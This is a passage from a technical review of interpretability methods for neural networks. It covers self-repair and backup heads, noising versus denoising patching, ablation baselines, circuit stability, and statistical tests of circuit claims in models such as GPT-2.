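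Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their account, each later unit responds to a signal with a fixed gain that is present before any ablation. Across four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they studied responded linearly in this way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct each other several times on nearly every token of an ordinary run. Both results suggest that much of what looks like repair is normal computation that ablation exposes. They don't show that self-repair has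 one mechanism, since normalisation and cancelling neurons could both produce roughly linear responses.

### Does self-repair break modularity?

Modularity is the assumption that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations of all the others unchanged. Self-repair doesn't violate modularity, even though other units behave differently after the removal, because their equations stay the same. In the example above, S equals max(0, 1 − P) both before and after someone sets P to 0, and S changes only because P does. A transformer's weights don't change during an intervention either, so every later unit applies the same function to a different input. Retraining a network after removing a filter, as some measures of importance require, breaks modularity because it rewrites the other equations.

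Fitted surrogates have no such guarantee. If P is 1 on every recorded input, S is always 0, and a regression will predict that S is 0 whatever P is. Removing P from the network then raises S to 1, so the fitted equation fails, although the network's own equation for S still holds. Compensation is therefore a reason to distrust a surrogate's predictions about removals, especially if the recordings contain few cases where the backup was active.

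### Causes that hide each other

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these problems to an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both rocks hit at once, the breaking is overdetermined, meaning it has two sufficient causes. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time would not identify her throw as a cause.

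Simultaneous overdetermination could also occur in a network if two neurons each pushed a later neuron close to its maximum. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model when he wrote. Effects in networks tend to add up, and when they do, each cause makes a measurable difference. The evidence for preemption is better, because Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the three heads that copy the correct name are removed.

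Mueller writes that removing single units would reveal the primary cause in such a case and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name-copying heads from GPT-2 at once, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight documented backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

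Their method for finding backups measures each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the primary heads, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the opening example, removing S does nothing while P is 1 but lowers Y from 1 to 0 once P is gone. On GPT-2's name-completion task, this ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance. The method therefore detects backups for a particular set of heads, which the analyst has to supply.

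Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. No score based on these can distinguish the two, and neither can a regression if the backup never varies.

Even the label "backup" needs checking. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined the four backup heads that behave most like the name-copying heads. For three of them, the effect was about the same whether or not the name-copying heads were present.

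### Effects that do not chain

Even if every edge along a path in a diagram is strong, the unit at the start may not affect the one at the end. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

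The opening example has the same structure. P affects S, S affects Y, and P has no total effect on Y. Wright's rule gives the right answer if we include both paths, since 1 + (−1)(1) = 0. With a threshold, the rule can fail even when there is only one path. Let m = x and y = max(0, m − 2). Moving m from 0 to 4 raises y by 2, or 0.5 per unit, so the edge from m to y looks substantial. But moving x from 0 to 1 changes m and leaves y at 0.

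Mueller argues that when one unit affects a second and the second affects a third, we can generally infer that the first affects the third only under two conditions. The second unit must be a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the first to the third passes through it, and the first must be able to set the second to any of its values. The whole residual stream can be a bottleneck, but single neurons, heads and features rarely are.

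Keeping only units that affect the output also leaves gaps. Mueller found one in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a feature for succession with no incoming edges, so it didn't explain how the network computes that feature. He repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the output, and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. He recommends reading each edge as a local relationship by default. Regression coefficients are already local, so they fit that reading, but his recommendation also rules out multiplying them along a path without further evidence.

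### AND, OR and additive edges

Whether a test of single edges detects a cause depends on how the receiver combines its inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of receiver. An AND receiver needs all its senders, an OR receiver needs at least one, and an additive receiver sums them. They also distinguish two kinds of patching: noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run.

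Suppose a receiver has two senders, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows what happens to the receiver when an analyst changes one sender. The last column gives each sender's weight in a regression on data where all four combinations of sender values are equally common.

| Receiver | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|
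| AND | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss OR edges. A method that removes edges one after another will keep one edge into each OR receiver, because removing the first makes the second essential. Which edge it keeps depends on the order of the tests. Gradient methods that score all edges in the intact model may miss both.

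Regression gives both OR edges a clear weight here, which is an advantage over noising. But it gives AND edges the same weight, so an analyst can't tell from the coefficients whether removing one sender would disable the receiver. The advantage also disappears if the senders are duplicates, as in a dataset of clean and corrupted prompts where both senders change together.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for edges with both noising and denoising. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do. As the classification predicts, removing two edges into the same AND receiver in GPT-2 small did about as much damage as removing one, while removing a single OR edge did little. The OR edges into a receiver almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

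The classification depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff for each search, and Chen and colleagues assume that both searches should keep the same number of edges. The proportions of the three kinds also varied with the search method, so they can't yet be treated as properties of GPT-2 itself. The three kinds also don't cover every case, although the paper claims that they do. For example, a unit might multiply two senders that are both 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The method would call these edges additive because changing either sender alone moves the product from 1 to −1 in both directions of patching, but changing both senders leaves the product at 1.

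### Scoring sets of units

The gap between noising and denoising is a measure of interaction. For a unit M, write Y(c, c) for the output when M and the rest of the network both have clean values, Y(c, k) when M is clean and the rest of the run is corrupted, and so on. The difference between M's noising and denoising effects is

$$Y(c,c) - Y(k,c) - Y(c,k) + Y(k,k).$$

The difference between a component's denoising and noising effects is zero if its contribution simply adds to everything else. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that this difference can be large in practice. One of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small has a denoising effect of 2.58 and a noising effect of 0.29. Using either number alone as the main measure of this head's importance would be misleading.

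The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. On a subject-verb task where the prompts differ in one word, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On name completion with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

The effect of one group of heads can change sign when another group is corrupted, and a single coefficient can't represent such an effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

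These results also matter for interpreting CircuitLasso's test on InterpBench. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined transformers compiled from the 129 programs in the InterpBench repository, and in 99 of them every interaction was effectively zero. If the benchmark's trained transformers resemble the compiled ones in this respect, recovering their circuits is weak evidence of how a method would handle backups.

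In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to score units together without testing every possible set, by averaging the effect of patching over many sets of heads. Some versions also hold randomly chosen later heads, called witnesses, at their ordinary values so that they can't compensate. For name completion in GPT-2, noising gave the backup heads a larger effect (0.74) than the name-copying heads (0.14). With witnesses, the order reversed, to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name-copying heads.

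Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, gives every head an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to be in a set. It repeatedly draws sets, patches them, measures the change in the output, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets with larger effects. The sets are large at first and shrink during training. The researchers tested it on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and measured three things:

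- faithfulness, the performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted;
- "kill", the performance lost when the circuit itself is corrupted;
- "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks.

The table shows averages over the 15 combinations, with extra weight on small circuits. Higher is better, and all methods rank heads by signed scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
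|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods on faithfulness and kill, but it is practically tied with exact patching, which ignores interactions between heads. Choosing the best setting separately for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54. This tuning biases the comparison in JuntaLearner's favour, since exact patching has no settings to choose.

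JuntaLearner uses witnesses to block compensation, but using all the eligible ones lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, witnesses improved only the net score. Training on shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads in all three models. The method's clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97. It ranks heads, not edges, so it would need to be extended before it could be used to check edge scores.

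### What to put in the unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its value, and the common replacements measure different things. Setting it to zero shows what happens if the unit contributes nothing. Setting it to its mean shows what its variation across inputs contributes. Using its value from another prompt shows what the difference between the two prompts contributes through that unit.

The answers can differ greatly. Let P normally lie between 5 and 7, with a mean of 6, and let

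$$y = P + 10\max(0,\, 4 - P).$$

The second term is zero on every normal input. On an input where P is 6, replacing P with its mean changes nothing, and replacing it with 5 from another prompt lowers y by 1. Setting P to zero activates the normally idle pathway represented by the second term, raising y from 6 to 40. An analyst who only tried zero would conclude that P strongly suppresses y, even though y rises with P throughout its normal range.

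Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is off most of the time, but it may be far outside the normal range of an attention head's output. The mean can also be abnormal. Mueller cites a case where two neurons' joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which no input produces. Rushing and Nanda tested three replacements for the output of one head in Pythia-160M, on tokens where its direct effect was large. Replacing the output shortened the residual stream on 91% of tokens with values from other text, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They suggest avoiding zero, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or patching individual paths.

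An intervention can set each unit to a normal value and still produce an abnormal combination. The impossible combination B = 2 and C = 5 did no harm in the small network only because its equations are linear. In a transformer, analysts can limit the risk by choosing prompts that differ very little, but this can also hide units. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, noising with corrupted prompts that only swap the two names would leave all four induction heads in the name-completion circuit out of the top 26. They show up when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

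Patching one direction within a layer can also create an abnormal state. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, u and v. The value of u varies between prompts but has no effect on anything later. The value of v is always 0, but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (3, 0), so patching the whole layer does not change the output. Patching only the component along the diagonal between the two axes moves the activation from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the output rises by 1. The diagonal seems to carry information that the network uses, although the effect runs through a pathway that is inactive on every unpatched prompt.

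Searching for the most effective direction makes this mistake more likely. A patch along a direction at an angle θ to the u axis changes the output by sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees, so the search would select the diagonal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites Makelov and colleagues (2023) and Grant and colleagues (2026) on how the way an intervention is constructed can lead to puzzling results. One defence of such patches is that a pathway that is idle on one set of prompts may be important on others. Patching the whole layer is a useful check. If that has no effect but patching one direction has a large effect, either the direction uses an idle pathway or another direction normally cancels its effect.

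### Sufficiency, necessity and rival circuits

A set of units is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is corrupted, and necessary if corrupting it destroys the behaviour. Each sender of an OR receiver is sufficient but not necessary, and each sender of an AND receiver is necessary but not sufficient. Circuit faithfulness tests sufficiency, but an analyst who wants to disable a behaviour needs evidence of necessity, because a backup outside a perfectly faithful circuit could preserve the behaviour.

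Chen and colleagues show that reproducing a behaviour and destroying it lead to different circuits. The smallest set of edges that reproduces a behaviour contains every AND and additive edge, but only one edge into each OR receiver. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and additive edge, but only one edge into each AND receiver. Neither set is unique. With ten OR receivers that have two senders each, 1,024 equally small circuits reproduce the behaviour, and faithfulness cannot be used to choose between them. In GPT-2 small, circuits from searches that used only noising varied more across random seeds than those from searches that used both noising and denoising. The circuits from the combined searches were more complete but about equally faithful.

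The toy experiment in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* singled out one set of units but couldn't distinguish between its edges. It used four tests. Two swap the activations of a candidate set between a clean and a corrupted run to check whether the set is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. The other two swap the activations of everything outside the set. A set is complete if clean activations outside it can't restore the behaviour while the set itself stays corrupted, and independent if corrupted activations outside it can't destroy the behaviour.

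Several sets had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one scored highest on both of the other tests, which examined the sets' surroundings. These tests therefore eliminated sets that the sufficiency and necessity tests could not. Determining the edges requires interventions on single edges, because when an analyst fixes every unit in a set at a recorded value, the edges between those units don't affect the result.

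## Testing a causal reading of an edge score

Interventions on single edges can also test whether a fitted surrogate deserves a causal reading. The procedure is:

1. Fit the equations to recordings, then freeze them.
2. Intervene in the network in ways that played no part in the fitting.
3. Compare the changes that the equations predict with the changes that occur.

In the small network, regressing C on A alone gave C = 2A, which predicts that raising A by 1 will raise C by 2. But raising A doesn't change C. The equation C = 2B makes the same prediction about B, and raising B by 1 does raise C by 2.

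The intervention must match the effect the score is meant to measure. The coefficient of B in the true equation for Y is −1, a direct effect, so the test must raise B while holding C fixed. An analyst who let C change with B would see Y rise by 5 and wrongly reject a correct equation.

One way to summarise many such tests is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta - \hat\Delta)^2}{\sum \Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the actual change and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one. R is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the equations do no better than always predicting no change. If someone raises A and B by 1 in turn, C = 2A predicts changes of 2 and 0, the actual changes are 0 and 2, and R is −1. For CircuitLasso, which claims only to rank connections, the rank correlation between weights and actual changes would be a fairer measure. Either way, the tested edges should include some with a fitted weight of zero,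 or the test can't reveal missing edges.

None of the surrogates built by Narendra, Harradon, Meherab, Yin and their colleagues has faced this test on its edges.

### Why held-out activations are not enough

The usual check on a regression is to predict held-out data. This detects overfitting, but C = 2A passes, explaining 80% of the variance of C on new inputs as it did on the old ones. A different kind of input might expose the error. For example, if U1 and U2 had a correlation of 0.5 in the new data, the best slope would be 2.5 instead of 2. But the false equation C = 2A + D, where D = U2, predicts C exactly on every possible input, so refuting it requires more than held-out recordings. Changing A in a single run is enough.

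Held-out interventions can mislead too if they are the same kind the analyst used for fitting. Suppose an analyst fits a line to the earlier unit, y = P + 10 max(0, 4 − P), using runs where P is either 6 or set to zero. The line predicts further zeroings perfectly, but it also predicts that lowering P from 6 to 5 will raise y by 5.7, when y actually falls by 1. The test should therefore include replacement values that the fitting didn't use. It should also include some joint changes to several units, since self-repair can hide the effect of changing one.

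### How much the scores vary

Any test on a sample of prompts gives an estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applies this point to the search for circuits. An edge's exact score on one prompt is its output effect, and the target is the average of this score over all prompts of the task. Researchers estimate this average from a dataset, then use a selection rule to turn the estimates into a circuit.

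Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks, name completion and comparing years. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, the gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. On the year task, EAP's scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact scores, but their relative variation was higher because their means were smaller by a larger factor.

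Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But an edge whose average lies near the cutoff can still easily drop in or out of the selected set.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search with EAP-IG, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The Jaccard index of two circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Newly generated datasets gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes of wording. The gap is puzzling because new datasets of the same size should carry as much sampling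 noise as resampled ones, though differences in dataset size might explain it.

The edges found also depend on the search settings. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the search found 28 edges under one setting and 10 under another, with only three in common, yet both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts. On name completion, seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits reproduce so little of the model's behaviour, their instability is only weak evidence that good circuits would be unstable too.

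Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting such figures routinely and tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of it may come from small samples or approximation error.

An analyst could check a regression the same way, by refitting it to resampled sentences, but a stable coefficient can still be causally wrong. With 1,000 inputs to the small network, the slope of C on A would fall between 1.94 and 2.06 in about 95% of resamples, although the true effect of A on C is 0.

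### How many tests are enough

Asiaee offers a guarantee for averages of this kind, called certified interventional fidelity. The analyst declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score Y between 0 and 1. The target is

$$\theta = E[\,Y(X, I)\,],$$

the average score over inputs X and interventions I from those distributions. If the analyst fixes the number of tests n in advance, the sample average lies within

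$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests.

This bound doesn't hold for an analyst who watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals. With the stated probability, every interval in the sequence contains θ, however often the analyst checks. The simple kind doesn't account for how much the scores vary. For each candidate value of θ, the "betting" kind tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once the capital has grown by a factor of 1/δ. The betting intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little.

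The table gives the number of tests needed at 95% confidence. The first two rows concern a digit classifier from which Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaces some units' activations with those from another image and checks whether the full and pruned networks still agree. The other rows concern how much of GPT-2's normal preference for the right name returns when heads' clean activations are restored in a corrupted run.

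| Claim | Estimate | Simple sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network agrees at least 90% of the time | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Pruned network agrees at least 95% of the time | 0.990 | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 heads restore at least 90% | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
| 13 heads restore at least 95% | 0.972 | over 2,000 | 357 |
| 3 heads restore at least 95% | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 840 |

The guarantee covers only the declared distributions. In the first two rows, each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. When that chance was 50%, the same pruned network's agreement fell to 0.689. Asiaee also stresses that the method addresses estimation and can't establish that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

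For a surrogate, the score could be 1 when an equation predicts the actual change to within 20%, and 0 otherwise. By the formula above, 500 tests would measure the success rate to within about 6 percentage points. At two runs per test, this requires only 1,000 runs, so checking a sample of edges takes little compute even where measuring all of them is infeasible. Most edges chosen at random would have a fitted weight of zero, so the analyst could sample edges with large weights more often and reweight the results. Asiaee's method allows this, though it widens the worst-case bounds.

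### Tests for whole circuits

A faithfulness score means little without a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests that supply one, and applied them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, built into transformers by design, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. Three of the tests are strict:

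- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added edge usually does.

The synthetic circuits did well. Of the others, the induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for name completion and comparing years failed all three tests.

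A circuit passes the first two tests when the data show no significant difference or dependence, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of differences, so a circuit would pass even if it scored far higher than the model on half the prompts and far lower on the rest.

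Looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. They are also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues removed about half the edges from the year circuit and a fifth from the name circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The minimality test would be useful for edge scores in general. CircuitLasso needs a cutoff to decide which weights count as edges, and the effects of randomly chosen edges would provide one. This assumes that most random edges are irrelevant to the task, which is plausible for a narrow task but hard to verify.

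### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An explanation of a network should also account for the network's errors, which the surrogate for LeNet5 failed to do. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for this. On name completion in GPT-2 small, with everything outside the circuit set to its mean, four circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Average scores hide this difference because errors are rare (225 in 26,000 prompts in one test set).

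Errors tend to be narrow decisions that a small disturbance could flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap in agreement remained for every name-completion circuit but shrank or disappeared for several circuits on science questions. The name-completion circuits therefore seem to omit something specific. Restoring 63 combinations of attention head and position to the published circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

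Reproducing a model's errors isn't sufficient evidence of a correct mechanism. In another experiment, shifting the output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as changing the replacement activations did. Checking whether a fitted surrogate matches the model's errors in ordinary runs tests only prediction. Including error prompts among the held-out interventions would make the test causal.

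### Stating the claim precisely

A test can only support a claim if the claim is definite. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things, which the small network can illustrate:

- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the direct effect of B on Y.
- The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the question concerns, such as changing B while holding C fixed.
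- The equivalence class is the set of answers that the evidence can't tell apart. With ordinary runs alone, it contains every pair of weights with b + 2c = 5. A run that changes C alone reduces it to one pair, −1 and 3.

They also audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They ranked methods and claims on three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and counted a gap when a claim's wording suggested a higher level than its method could support. They found a gap in 53.5% of claims. Most gaps were one level, typically because a patching result was described in language such as "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit would suffice.

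The audit has serious limits, most of which Joshi and colleagues state themselves. A language model made the main annotations, and when seven models repeated the classification, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Agreement on the level of a claim's wording fell short of the threshold set in advance. Hedges such as "may encode" didn't lower a claim's level, and treating conventional phrases more leniently reduced the overall share of claims with a gap to 47.0%. Such choices can change a claim's level. For example, the audit's codebook places the verb "encodes" on the counterfactual level, while the paper's own checklist treats it as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns wording and isn't evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

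### Can anyone verify a counterfactual?

A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The standard method for evaluating one has three steps: inferring the background factors behind the case, changing the variable of interest, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and they call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision.

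This seems too pessimistic for the activations of a network, because the background factors are just the input, which the analyst has. In the small network, one rerun of the same input confirmed the counterfactual claim that Y would have been 13 instead of 10 if C had been 5. Méloux and colleagues likewise treat the effect for a fixed input and corruption as exactly computable. If software picks the output words at random, the rerun must also repeat the random draws.

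The difficulty arises again when the variables aren't activations. For example, whether a chatbot would have refused a request if the request had seemed more harmful depends on what "more harmful" means inside the network, and different ways of setting that variable could have different effects. Joshi and colleagues are right that answering the question requires further assumptions.

A surrogate's variables raise a similar problem. For the rectifier y = max(0, x), with x normally distributed around 0, the fitted line is roughly y = 0.4 + 0.5x. At x = 1 the line predicts 0.9 and the true output is 1, so the remainder is 0.1. If we treat that remainder as a fixed background factor, the surrogate predicts y = 2 at x = 3, but the network gives 3 because the remainder depends on x. So the dispute is largely about which variables a claim refers to. Even a verified counterfactual about activations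 covers only one input.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers would set these questions aside. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should measure progress by success on well-chosen tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the stand-in task but fail at the goal. They cite classifiers, built on SAE features, that stopped working when the data changed.

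The pragmatic view is right when someone can test the intended use directly. A regression of C on A is a good way to monitor C, and its accuracy on new inputs is the appropriate evidence for that use. It is useless for controlling C, because changing A does not change C. CircuitLasso's removal of gender features from a profession classifier also succeeds by this standard, because accuracy on the balanced test set measured whether the removal achieved its purpose.

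The table matches each kind of edge score to the claim it supports alone and to a test that a stronger claim would need.

| Edge score | Claim it supports | Stronger claim | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From weights | The first unit can feed into the second with this strength | The edge matters on real inputs | Patch the edge on a sample of inputs |
| From regression | The first unit helps predict the second on inputs like those recorded | Changing the first unit changes the second by this amount | Held-out interventions with the second unit's other inputs fixed |
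| From gradients | A tiny change would have an effect at this rate on this input | Replacing the activation has the estimated effect | Exact patching of a random sample of edges |
| From interventions, on one input | This replacement had this effect in this case | The edge has this average effect on the task | Repeat on new inputs and replacement values, with confidence intervals |
| From interventions, averaged | These replacements had this average effect on inputs of this kind | The behaviour depends on this edge and no other route can replace it | Joint interventions on possible backups, and a search for rival circuits |
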